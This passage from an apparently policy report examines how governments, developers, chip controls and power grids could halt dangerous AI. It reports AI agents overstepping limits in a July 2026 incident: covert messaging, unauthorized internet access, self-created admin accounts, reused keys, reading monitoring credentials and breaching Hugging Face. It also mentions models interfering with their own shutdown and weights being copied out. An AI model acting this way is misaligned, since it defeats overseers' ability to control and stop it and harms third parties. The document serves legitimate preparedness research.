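The House of Commons debated the Bill on June 16, four days after the American order against Anthropic. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, cited that order as a reason to worry about Britain's dependence on foreign suppliers, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). MPs voted on three amendments that day, but not Sobel's, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The Bill then passed to the House of Lords.

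Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tabled a stronger version there in August. The amendment, listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would have put duties on data center operators and companies that deploy AI systems on a large scale. Anyone who broke the rules could have faced up to two years in prison. But a Grand Committee can change a bill only if nobody present objects, so the amendment could not pass at that stage against the government's wishes.

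On September 11, the UK government rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for dangerous AI. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*). According to a BBC report relayed by Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), its reason was that blocking dangerous models inside Britain would do little if they remained available or were developed elsewhere.

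That is a good objection to relying on market access, including under the EU's power, but it is weak against Sobel's amendment, which was mainly about data centers in Britain. If a minister shuts down a site outside London, whatever is running there stops. The operators of an attack might move it abroad, but this could take time, and an agent that existed only at that site would be gone. The government was right that the power wouldn't protect Britain from most AI emergencies, but it could still help in the few that started there.

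Ministers also worry about losing access to American models. Business secretary Jonathan Reynolds said on December 6 that no single country could pass a law to slow or regulate frontier AI, and that trying might cut Britain off from the best systems (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials fear that if Britain creates a new regulator, its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, could lose early access to them. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, replied that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

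There is some evidence on how much regulation affects access. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites a finding by the Centre for the Governance of AI that developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11 percent in the EU. The gap between the UK and the EU is small, given that the EU has a full AI law and Britain doesn't. The figures are also weak evidence about the effects of a last-resort power, which would place almost no burden on a developer until an emergency. Compulsory testing before every release, which Reynolds also opposes, is more likely to cause delays.

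### What British ministers can already do

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 may already allow most of what Sobel wanted. It defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or, in the case of war or terrorism, national security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption to energy, communications or health services. The emergency must have happened, be happening or be "about to occur", and new rules must be needed urgently because existing law might be too slow or too weak.

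If those conditions hold, the government can make emergency regulations containing any provision it considers appropriate and proportionate for dealing with the emergency. The regulations can prohibit specified activities, authorise taking or destroying property, and override other laws. The monarch normally makes them on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if involving the monarch would cause serious delay. They could take effect within hours. They lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Courts can strike them down.

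Unlike Sobel's amendment, the Act can apply before a model is released. If ministers had good evidence that a training run in Britain was about to produce a system that would escape and attack hospitals, they could probably order a halt to the run. Doing so would be much harder if the danger were months away or experts disagreed about it. No comparable American statute covers an accident at a domestic AI company so directly.

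However, nobody has tested this. British governments did not use Part 2 even in the COVID-19 pandemic, when they relied on public health law and a new statute that Parliament passed in days. The Act also doesn't require data centers to prepare for a shutdown. A minister could sign regulations and then discover that nobody had a phone number for the site's duty engineer, or that the operator couldn't tell which racks were running the model. Sobel's amendment would have done more to provide the equipment, communications and practice that make an order work than to extend ministers' legal authority.

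The Bill would help with some of this. It would let ministers give directions to regulated companies, including data center operators, for national security reasons. A direction might conceivably require a shutdown. Ministers would normally publish their directions to Parliament unless national security prevented it, according to a letter MPs discussed in TheyWorkForYou's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Companies would also have to report serious incidents within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The Bill was not yet law in early December, and the Lords were due to consider it again on December 7.

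The government has also moved closer to Sobel's position since rejecting the amendment. In October the AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, announced a specialist team or other "specialist capability" to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. A week later the government tabled its own addition to the Bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the addition is meant to establish how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed regulations to follow after consultation. According to Smith, ministers could inspect AI developers anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and penalize those that refused. The rules could apply to a developer because a British power company or data center used its model. The addition would improve the government's chances of recognizing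 an emergency, but neither account describes a power to stop a model.

### China's written powers

Chinese officials have wide emergency powers, although few of the laws behind them mention AI. The Cybersecurity Law allows the State Council, China's cabinet, to approve temporary restrictions on network communications in a particular area to protect national security or public order. The Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, lets local governments control buildings, equipment and electricity supplies in an area after a public-security incident. Neither power requires a court order. Because both powers apply to places and infrastructure, officials could use them on a data center whether it was training a model or running one for users.

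China's AI-specific rules are narrower. Under measures from 2023, regulators can order a company to suspend a generative AI service that breaks the rules, and providers of influential public services must pass a security assessment and register. But like the EU's rules, these measures don't cover AI that hasn't been put on the market, so they don't apply to organizations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China.

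China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI among the risks to prepare for, using the word *anquan*, which means both safety and security. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks. Neither document, as published, creates a dedicated procedure for shutting down a model. Rules in force since November 2025 require operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious cybersecurity incident within one hour and most other network operators to do so within four.

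### What China has actually shut down

In China, the state's practical control matters more than any of these laws. State-owned companies run the three main telecom networks and nearly all of the electricity grid. Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, which run much of the cloud computing, are not state-owned, but none could openly defy an order from Beijing for long. Officials could usually have a data center's power cut without first settling whether a statute allowed it.

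Officials have used this control on both networks and public AI services. After deadly riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, the authorities cut most of the region's internet access for about ten months. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign, regulators removed more than 3,500 rule-breaking AI products, including apps and websites. During that June's university entrance exams, several competing chatbots disabled photo recognition to stop students from photographing questions and asking for answers. It isn't clear whether officials ordered this, but the episode shows that rival companies in China can restrict the same capability at the same time.

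The best precedent for shutting down computing itself is China's 2021 crackdown on bitcoin mining, which, like advanced AI, uses large buildings full of specialized chips. On June 18, officials in Sichuan province told power companies to cut off 26 suspected mines within two days. China's share of the world's bitcoin mining fell from about a third in June to almost nothing in July, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. By September it was back above a fifth, because miners had gone underground or had been hiding their location all along.

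China could probably shut down a known data center within hours or days, but it might then have trouble confirming that nobody had restarted the work elsewhere. A frontier training run is harder to scatter than Bitcoin mining because its chips need very fast connections between them. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, so copies of a model would be harder to find than a training run.

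None of these episodes involved halting the training of a frontier model, and China has published no evidence that it has rehearsed doing so. Secrecy could also delay a shutdown order, because a company or local official who fears punishment may hide an incident, as officials in Wuhan did early in the COVID-19 outbreak. China's leading developers also release many models with open weights and have trained some in data centers in Southeast Asia, where Chinese power companies can't cut the electricity.

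### The seven parts and the chips

The three governments also differ in how much AI computing capacity there is in their territory to shut down. Epoch AI, which tracks large AI computing clusters, estimated in spring 2025 that the United States hosted about 75 percent of the capacity in its data and China about 15 percent. A Federal Reserve analysis of similar data put the EU at about 5 percent, and Britain had at most a few percent. These figures are rough and more than a year old, and the data covered perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing capacity.

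| | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Company reports; alerts from scientists | AI Security Institute tests; 24-hour reports under the Bill | Reports within one to four hours, if officials and companies are honest |
| Authority | Commission, over models on the EU market | Ministers, under the untested 2004 Act | State Council and local governments |
| Addressees | Companies that offer models in the EU | Anyone in the UK, but no list for AI emergencies | Registered AI services, telecom and power companies |
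| Channel | Company's EU representative; no emergency line in the Act | Nothing dedicated to a shutdown | State and Communist Party chains of command |
| Execution | By the company | By the operator, with no duty to prepare | Shown for networks, power and public AI services |
| Verification | Simple for public services only | No set procedure | Poor in the bitcoin crackdown |
| Restart | Negotiated commitments | Rules lapse within 30 days; no safety test | At officials' discretion |
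| Reaches a training run? | No | Probably, if danger is imminent | Yes, in practice |
| Share of AI computing, 2025 | About 5 percent | A few percent at most | About 15 percent |

China comes closest to having the power to shut down advanced AI, but even a fully effective Chinese shutdown would have left about 85 percent of the computing power in Epoch AI's data running. Britain and the EU together could reach less than a tenth of that computing power. In most emergencies, a European government's fastest option would be to call the US government or the American company concerned, and neither would be legally required to do what it asked.

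## Stopping models and training runs inside companies

The model's developer usually has to carry out a shutdown order, whichever government gives it. Shutting down a public service can take a few hours or less, as the June withdrawal showed. Shutting down a model that the company uses internally can take more than a week, as OpenAI learned in July 2026, because staff first have to find every running copy.

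### Withdrawing a public service

A customer's software reaches a model by sending a key, a secret string of characters, with every request. The developer can cut off one customer by cancelling the key or suspending the account, although someone misusing the model may come back with a new or stolen one.

To withdraw the model from all users, engineers set the company's servers to refuse new requests for it. They also have to end sessions already in progress, since an agent may spend hours on a single request, and then shut down the running copies. Some of an agent's work can continue after the shutdown. For example, a program it set up to run every night on a customer's computer will keep running until the customer removes it. The customer also holds the passwords the agent was using for email, databases or payments, so the developer can't revoke them.

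Other companies may also be running copies of the model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example, all sell access to Anthropic's models through their own clouds. If a partner operates the service, the developer may need the partner's staff to turn it off. The effect of an order addressed only to the developer would then depend on the contract between the two companies.

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, set out the plan that most later proposals for graduated shutdowns resemble. It describes five kinds of measure. A developer can block particular users, limit how often anyone uses the model, remove features, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. Shutdown can mean withdrawing the model from the market, powering off the machines that host it, destroying it, or barring its return until an independent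 reviewer approves. Much of the list comes from earlier work by Shevlane and colleagues, but the paper adds an emergency procedure with triggers, decision-makers and fallbacks.

In one of their examples, a company learns that someone has used its model to design a dangerous new pathogen. It calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model running only for a pre-approved list of safety-critical customers, and moves everyone else to the previous model until it has fixed the problem. Attackers could keep using a model despite such a list by breaking into trusted customers' accounts, so in another scenario the company decides to cut those customers off as well.

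Fallbacks, which can be older models, ordinary software or human staff, need the most preparation. O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to write them into their contracts, and worried that shutdowns would get harder as more products came to depend on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, both before many other businesses were relying on them.

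The report leaves open who inside a company should be able to order a stop. One approach it describes is the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker on the line can pull to halt production. Some stops would have to be automatic, because a model would finish giving someone instructions for a weapon before any human could react.

### Pausing a training run

Scheduling software assigns a training run to a cluster of chips, and an engineer with the right permissions can cancel the run with a command. Large clusters break down often, so the training program regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains the model's weights and the other numbers needed to resume training from that point. Cancelling the run loses only the work done since the last checkpoint.

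The later stages of training are more complicated to stop. In reinforcement learning, many copies of the model attempt tasks as agents, some of them writing and executing code, and the software rewards success. In May, OpenAI's agents began leaving unauthorized messages for one another during such runs. To halt a run like this, engineers have to stop the agents and the machines executing their code, as well as the process that adjusts the weights.

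The main cost of pausing a training run is idle hardware. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day, but the company can usually find other work for them. When the pause ends, engineers load the checkpoint and resume training.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) is the best public evidence that a leading developer can pause training. After the July incident, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI chose the timing and the exceptions, which a company under a government order could not do.

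Anyone who can open a checkpoint, the saved copy of a partly trained model, can resume the training run or use the model as it is. A pause therefore depends on keeping the checkpoint secure. Deleting the weights would remove this risk, but it would also destroy evidence that investigators need and a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Officials would also find it hard to confirm that nobody had kept a copy.

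OpenAI chose something in between for the model behind most of the July break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. This seems the right default in an emergency, because officials can still order deletion later but can't undo it.

A short pause delays training very little, so companies can let junior staff start one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that any member of the technical staff at a hypothetical government-backed laboratory could request a pause, which a single designated contact would carry out. Longer pauses would need more senior approval. Before training resumed, the technical teams would have to give the board a written argument, with evidence, that continuing was safe.

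### Finding every agent inside the company

When a company deploys a model internally, there are no customers to notice a copy that keeps running. Researchers may be using several versions of the model on different projects, along with newer models derived from it, and each may have access to code, data and other machines. Stopping them all requires a complete list, and it appears that nobody at OpenAI had one in July 2026.

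OpenAI was already monitoring many of its internal coding agents, but not the security tests where the trouble occurred. Many research jobs also shared one password for an internal service, which would have made it harder to tell the agents apart or cut off only one. In late August the company was still developing a tool that could find and halt tests across the company by type of job, agent or task.

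OpenAI also had to clean up after shutting down the agents. In the first hours of July 20, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used to exchange messages. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model had found keys left behind by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access. A stop order that named only the original model would not have covered those agents.

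Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, so the controls for stopping agents need to be out of their reach. OpenAI's agents came close to reaching such controls on July 19, when they read secrets that included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

Investigators may also need a working model, which is a good reason not to switch off every model at once. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruders, finishing in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they looked like attacks. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Hugging Face now advises other companies to vet such a model and have it ready before an incident. An order to halt all AI work at a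 developer should probably exempt an older model that responders can run on isolated machines.

### How fast OpenAI stopped its agents

The July incident is the best available test of how quickly a frontier developer can stop its own systems. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report, and times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the unauthorized message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
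| June 27 | A security alert led to one of the tests; on-call staff advised that stopping it was not required |
| July 5 | OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline |
| July 7 | Security tests resumed |
| July 8 | Agents were back on the internet |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19, 12:03 | A new alert reached OpenAI |
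| July 19, 17:37 | Staff began stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in and blocked new launches of the test |
| July 23 | Staff reported the whole model family shut down and locked its weights |
| July 25 | OpenAI stopped all training and inference for the main model and its derivatives |
| July 29 | Staff found one more checkpoint from the same family in use and shut it down |

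OpenAI got in touch with Hugging Face the day after the announcement, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

OpenAI took five hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the tests after the July 19 alert. In that time, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster. One agent also solved its assigned challenge three minutes before staff began the shutdown.

Finding the last known copy took ten days. If the government had ordered OpenAI on July 20 to shut down the model family and confirm that it had done so, the company could have honestly confirmed the shutdown on July 23 and been wrong. This is a strong argument for having someone outside the company check, as both the AI Kill Switch Act and California's proposed containment protocol would require.

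The ten days make the response look worse than it was. On July 20 OpenAI cut off outbound network access for the affected research jobs, so any copies still running after that could probably do much less harm. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes containing a system from neutralizing it. A contained system may still exist, but it can't operate freely. By that standard, OpenAI contained its agents about a day after the July 19 alert but took much longer to track down every copy.

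The longest delay came before that alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. On June 27, responders had already connected the suspicious activity to a particular test, but they let it continue. The leaders handling the July 5 incident lacked information held by the team that had seen the message board in May.

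Stopping the test in June might not have prevented the break-in, though. OpenAI paused its security tests in early July, which gave investigators some time, but they needed more. The company fixed the flaws it had found and restarted the tests two days later without understanding what the agents had been doing. The agents were online again just after midnight on July 8.

OpenAI has since added round-the-clock paging to its 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity, and it is working on a system that would end a test if nobody answered the page. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) sets fully autonomous shutdown as the eventual goal for severe cases. The company also promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

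According to OpenAI, its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may do less well on a different one. They are also expensive, adding roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work being monitored. For comparison, experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

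### Promises and rehearsals

Leading developers publish safety frameworks that describe what they will do as their models become more dangerous, and some include a promise to stop development. OpenAI's April 2025 framework called for halting development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until the company had specified adequate safeguards. Meta's 2025 framework listed stopping development as the response to its highest level of risk.

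In its original policy, Anthropic committed to pause training whenever its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how such policies have changed, reports that Anthropic later replaced this with a commitment to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". In earlier versions, Anthropic had also promised to delete model weights in some circumstances. In February 2026 it removed its remaining commitment to pause on its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company reasoned that if one developer paused alone, less careful rivals would move ahead.

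That concern is reasonable for a pause lasting months but much weaker for a pause of a few days to investigate an incident, because a company would lose little of its lead. Anthropic's change therefore doesn't show that the company would refuse to stop in an emergency, but outsiders can no longer hold it to a published rule.

OpenAI's rule was tested in August, when the company found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It delayed the release and paused much of the work on Astra, while some training and testing continued under stricter security. Axios suggested this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risks. By November, OpenAI had released Astra models to the public.

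There is very little public evidence that anyone has rehearsed a shutdown. Anthropic's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), said the company would develop procedures for pausing training and for responding to severe jailbreaks and security incidents involving its model weights, and added "We will run exercises" to make sure it was ready. The reviewers gave this half marks, partly because it described future plans and said little about what staff would do. No developer appears to have published the results of such an exercise.

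*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends that AI companies, computing providers and government agencies hold regular joint tabletop simulations, in which staff talk through an imagined emergency. These would help people learn whom to call, but they would not have revealed the checkpoint that OpenAI found on July 29. A company could better test for such checkpoints by telling staff to shut down every copy of a model it is about to retire, then having an outside team search for any they missed.

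Governments have mostly not required companies to prepare for an emergency stop. Perez surveyed forty AI laws, policies and similar instruments in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, or when a system could resume operating.

### Copies that a developer can't switch off

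O'Brien and colleagues excluded open-weight models from their plan because they considered its restrictions "largely unenforceable" for those models. Hugging Face used a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 in its own investigation partly because nobody else could see or block what the company was doing, and an attacker could choose the model for the same reason.

Leaked weights are nearly as hard to recover. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone posted the weights on a public file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown notices, but the files had already spread. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model and kept it secret, even finding the copy might be impossible.

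An AI system could also copy its own weights to machines outside the company. A one-terabyte file, a plausible size for a large model, takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. On July 19, OpenAI took more than twice that long between the alert and the first stop. The July agents were apparently still running on OpenAI's chips, so shutting down the model worked. If one of them had copied the weights elsewhere and found enough chips to run them, OpenAI's order to its own staff would have come too late to stop it.

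An escaped copy could still be stopped, because it needs suitable chips, and most of those belong to companies that can suspend a customer's access. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests finding a rogue system through its internet addresses, or through watermarks and other traces in the text it produces. The paper describes shutting down a system confined to data centers as relatively straightforward. But stopping a copy that has spread to several countries would need cooperation from all of them.

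Stopping the original model still helps in all these cases because it removes the copies with the most computing power behind them and may prevent further theft. But officials shouldn't treat a developer's confirmation of a shutdown as the end of an emergency unless they also know that the weights stayed inside the company.

### Controls built into chips

Every copy of an AI model needs chips to run, so some researchers want to build controls into the chips. These controls would matter most when the operator is hostile or unknown, because a cooperative cloud company can already disconnect its own machines.

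One proposal would have chips report their rough location by measuring how quickly they exchange signals with trusted servers. This would help officials find chips that had been smuggled or moved. Another would limit how chips connect to each other, so that a buyer couldn't combine thousands of them for a large training run. This limit would do less to prevent inference, which needs far fewer chips.

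The proposal closest to an off-switch is a licence that expires. Each chip would run only while it held a valid digital licence, and a regulator could stop issuing renewals. Unlike a remote command, this could work on a chip that its owner had disconnected from the internet. But if licences lasted 30 days, a chip could keep running for up to 30 days after the regulator decided to stop it. Shorter licences would work faster, but a brief failure of the licensing system could then stop everyone's chips, including those used by hospitals and banks.

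Very little of this exists today. Nvidia's recent data-center chips can prove cryptographically that they are genuine and running approved internal software, which is a useful foundation. In late 2025 Nvidia also developed optional software for estimating a chip's location. But in August 2025, a few days after Chinese regulators summoned the company over suspicions that one of its chips contained a kill switch, Nvidia wrote that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers or hostile governments might learn to use them. Nvidia also has commercial reasons to object.

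Nvidia's security argument is serious, because a flaw in a shutdown control built into every new chip could let an attacker disable much of a country's computing at once, not just the service one company provides to its customers. The argument is weaker against location reporting, since a chip can report its location without having a shutdown control.

Adding controls to chips would also take time. A software update could add some functions to chips already in use, perhaps within months, but an uncooperative owner could refuse to install it. Tamper-resistant controls would probably need new hardware, which typically takes two years or more to go from design to mass production. Even then, the old chips would remain in service.

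Growth would shrink the old chips' share fairly quickly. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips was growing about 2.3-fold a year. If that continued and every new chip had the controls, uncontrolled chips would make up about 43 percent of the total after one year, 19 percent after two and 8 percent after three. Including two years to design the controls, they would cover more than 90 percent of computing power about five years after work began.

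Unless owners retired their old chips, the remaining 8 percent would equal all the computing power installed when the new chips went on sale, which would be more than enough to run today's frontier models. Chip controls could therefore restrict the largest future training runs long before they could stop someone from running a model that had already escaped.

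## Cutting power and network access to data centers

Chip controls are years away, so if a developer refuses a shutdown order or has lost control of its model, a government could turn to the companies that supply the data center with electricity and internet access. Although no chip can compute without electricity, disconnecting a data center from the grid may not stop any of its computers, because engineers design data centers to survive power cuts.

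### Where the electricity comes from

A large AI data center draws hundreds of megawatts from high-voltage transmission lines, and the biggest sites draw more than 1,000. One thousand megawatts can supply about 250,000 Texas homes at peak demand, according to *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* (Webb, 2026). Transformers lower the voltage, and an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) switches the servers to stored energy the instant grid power drops or fails.

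*Incident Review*, published by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, describes several kinds of uninterruptible power supply (UPS). Some sites use battery units of 2 to 5 megawatts that each serve a large block of servers, while others put a small battery in every rack. A third design uses a spinning flywheel to keep the current flowing while a diesel engine starts.

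The batteries usually need to last only a few minutes, until the generators take over. The generators can run for as long as they have fuel. The Uptime Institute, whose ratings are common in the industry, requires at least 12 hours' worth on site, and many operators store enough for a day or two. After that they depend on deliveries. A big diesel generator burns roughly 70 gallons an hour per megawatt, so a 100-megawatt site would need a 9,000-gallon tanker truck about every 77 minutes. A 1,000-megawatt site would need one every eight minutes. Officials could shut down a site running on diesel by stopping the trucks, but its stored fuel might last two days.

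Some AI sites have less backup than this, because a short outage does little harm to a training run. At other sites, companies build their own power plants to avoid waiting years for a grid connection. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI relied heavily on gas turbines at its first Memphis data center while it waited for more grid power. A site like that can keep running without the grid for as long as the gas pipeline supplies it.

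| Source | How long it can run the computers | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Indefinitely | Utility or site operator |
| Batteries or flywheels | Usually seconds to minutes | Site operator |
| Diesel generators | Often 12 to 48 hours, longer with deliveries | Site operator, or officials who block fuel deliveries |
| On-site gas plant | As long as gas arrives | Site operator or pipeline company |

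### When Virginia's data centers left the grid

Accidents in Virginia have already caused many data centers to disconnect from the grid at once. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a transmission line. Automatic equipment at both ends kept trying to put the line back into service, which caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but about 1,500 megawatts of data center load disconnected.

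NERC calls this a simultaneous loss, but its detailed account is a little more complicated. About 1,260 megawatts disconnected at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off the grid for hours. Many sites have controls that count dips and, after three within a minute, switch the site to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. The other 240 megawatts or so either disconnected at a different moment or came back sooner. The data centers' own equipment, not the utility's, disconnected all of this load.

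The effect on the grid was small. Its frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage climbed to 7 percent above its nominal level, and operators had to bring it down. NERC was worried mainly because grid operators had planned for losing a large power plant but not for losing so many customers at once.

A similar event followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on July 22, 2026. According to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of twelve other states, a line failed at 7:56 a.m. and 2,970 megawatts of data center load dropped off the grid. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts of load to drop off. PJM puts the total loss at about 3,800 megawatts, close to the 3,779-megawatt fall in demand across its system, although the two waves add up to 4,069. Its operators restored the balance between supply and demand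 in nine minutes, within the 30 that NERC allows.

The computers were largely unaffected. Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, writes in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that when a site switches to backup, it "keeps computing without dropping a transaction". The Virginia events were in effect accidental tests of cutting the grid connection across a region. They suggest that doing so would take hours to stop an AI system, if it stopped it at all.

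They also suggest that the grid could cope with the deliberate disconnection of one large site, especially if operators had time to reduce generation to match. Disconnecting a whole region's data centers at once would be riskier. Ricardo de Azevedo of ON.energy told Webb that losing 2.6 gigawatts (2,600 megawatts) at once could black out West Texas. His company sells backup systems that prevent such losses, so he has an interest in the warning. But the state's main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), also told regulators that larger losses could make the grid unstable. Sites would also have to be reconnected carefully, because suddenly restoring so much demand can disrupt the grid as badly as suddenly losing it.

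### Keeping data centers connected

Regulators have responded with "ride-through" rules, which require data centers to stay on the grid during brief disturbances. Texas adopted such rules on July 9, 2026, for sites that ERCOT approved to start drawing power on or after November 15, 2025. A site that trips off anyway may be ordered to disconnect. The head of the Texas Blockchain Council, which represents cryptocurrency miners, told Webb that complying would cost its members $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt.

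In November, PJM (2026) proposed similar requirements for computing sites of 50 megawatts or more, starting in January 2027. Existing sites would have a year to comply. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has also ordered NERC, which it oversees, to submit the first mandatory standards for data centers by December 31. These standards passed their final ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). National ride-through requirements should follow in 2027.

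These rules exist to keep data centers running, but they could also help a government find and stop one. Data centers are not currently on NERC's register of companies that must follow its standards, but its draft criteria would add most sites that draw at least 20 megawatts from a high-voltage connection. In May, NERC also asked grid planners to collect information on how each site's backup system behaves and how the site reconnects. Officials could use these records to identify a site's owner and predict how the site would respond to a power cut. The records would not show which AI models were running there, and a site with no grid connection might not appear in them.

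### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas law requires that utilities be able to disconnect new data centers. In the freeze of February 2021, millions of households lost power while nearby industrial sites kept running. Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG told Utility Dive that the law could prevent a repeat.

The main disconnection rule in the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, passed in 2025, applies to customers that connect at transmission voltage after December 31, 2025. Before a customer connects, its utility must have a procedure and any necessary equipment for cutting the customer's load during a "firm load shed", when utilities deliberately cut off customers to protect the grid. The grid operator, ERCOT, orders the load shed, and the utility carries it out, consulting the customer where feasible.

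Utility Dive gives the size threshold as 75 megawatts, but the law's text sets no minimum for this rule. Law firm Butler Snow's summary, *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, describes the rule as covering all non-critical customers at that voltage. The 75-megawatt figure comes from two other parts of the law: a voluntary program that pays customers to reduce demand with at least 24 hours' notice, and a backup power rule for which regulators may choose a lower threshold. The discrepancy matters little for frontier AI because the largest training sites use far more than 75 megawatts.

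The disconnection rule exempts critical natural gas facilities and industrial customers for whom losing power would create a danger on their own premises. A data center probably wouldn't qualify just because a hospital relied on it, since the danger would be at the hospital.

The backup rule applies to new large sites whose own generators can cover at least half their demand. Once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves available in the market, it can direct the utility to make such a site start its generators or reduce its load. A data center could therefore comply by starting its generators and keep all its chips running.

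Regulators applied the law strictly in an early case. In July 2026 they approved a 260-megawatt AI data center beside a wind farm, where the developer, Crusoe, already planned another of similar size. Crusoe argued that it would be disproportionate to force the entire site offline. But according to Utility Dive, the order requires the new data center to be able to cut its full load within 30 minutes, by physically opening a circuit breaker if necessary. ERCOT should give an hour's notice when possible.

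Chris Talley of GridTracker said that this design now "essentially requires full backup capacity", enough to run without the grid for a meaningful time, though he called that an untested assumption. Mondaq's *SB 6 Implementation Shaping Data Center Future in Texas* reports that developers are already adding generators and batteries to keep running when disconnected. So although the law makes it easier to cut data centers off from the grid, it may also be making some of them harder to shut down.

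The law lets ERCOT use these powers only in a grid emergency, so a dangerous AI model wouldn't be enough. But the same breakers and procedures would work for any lawful order to cut power. Lawmakers could add AI emergencies to the law when they meet in January 2027. Texas's utility regulator and ERCOT have already asked them for more authority over data centers, as Weber (2026) reported in *Texas energy agencies want more authority over data centers*.

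Texas's disconnection rule doesn't cover older sites, so it may take years for the law to reach most of the state's AI computing. In August, Governor Greg Abbott paused new data center connections while the state audited requests totaling 474 gigawatts (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*).

### Stopping the computers as well

To stop the computers, someone, normally the site's own staff, also has to disable the batteries and generators. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that refineries and chemical plants have emergency systems that halt a process when it becomes dangerous. Data center engineers usually aim to keep the computers running. Most American states follow an electrical code that relaxes some wiring rules for computer rooms with an emergency control that cuts power to the servers, cooling and batteries. Many operators of large sites follow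 the usual rules and leave out the control because someone might press the button by mistake.

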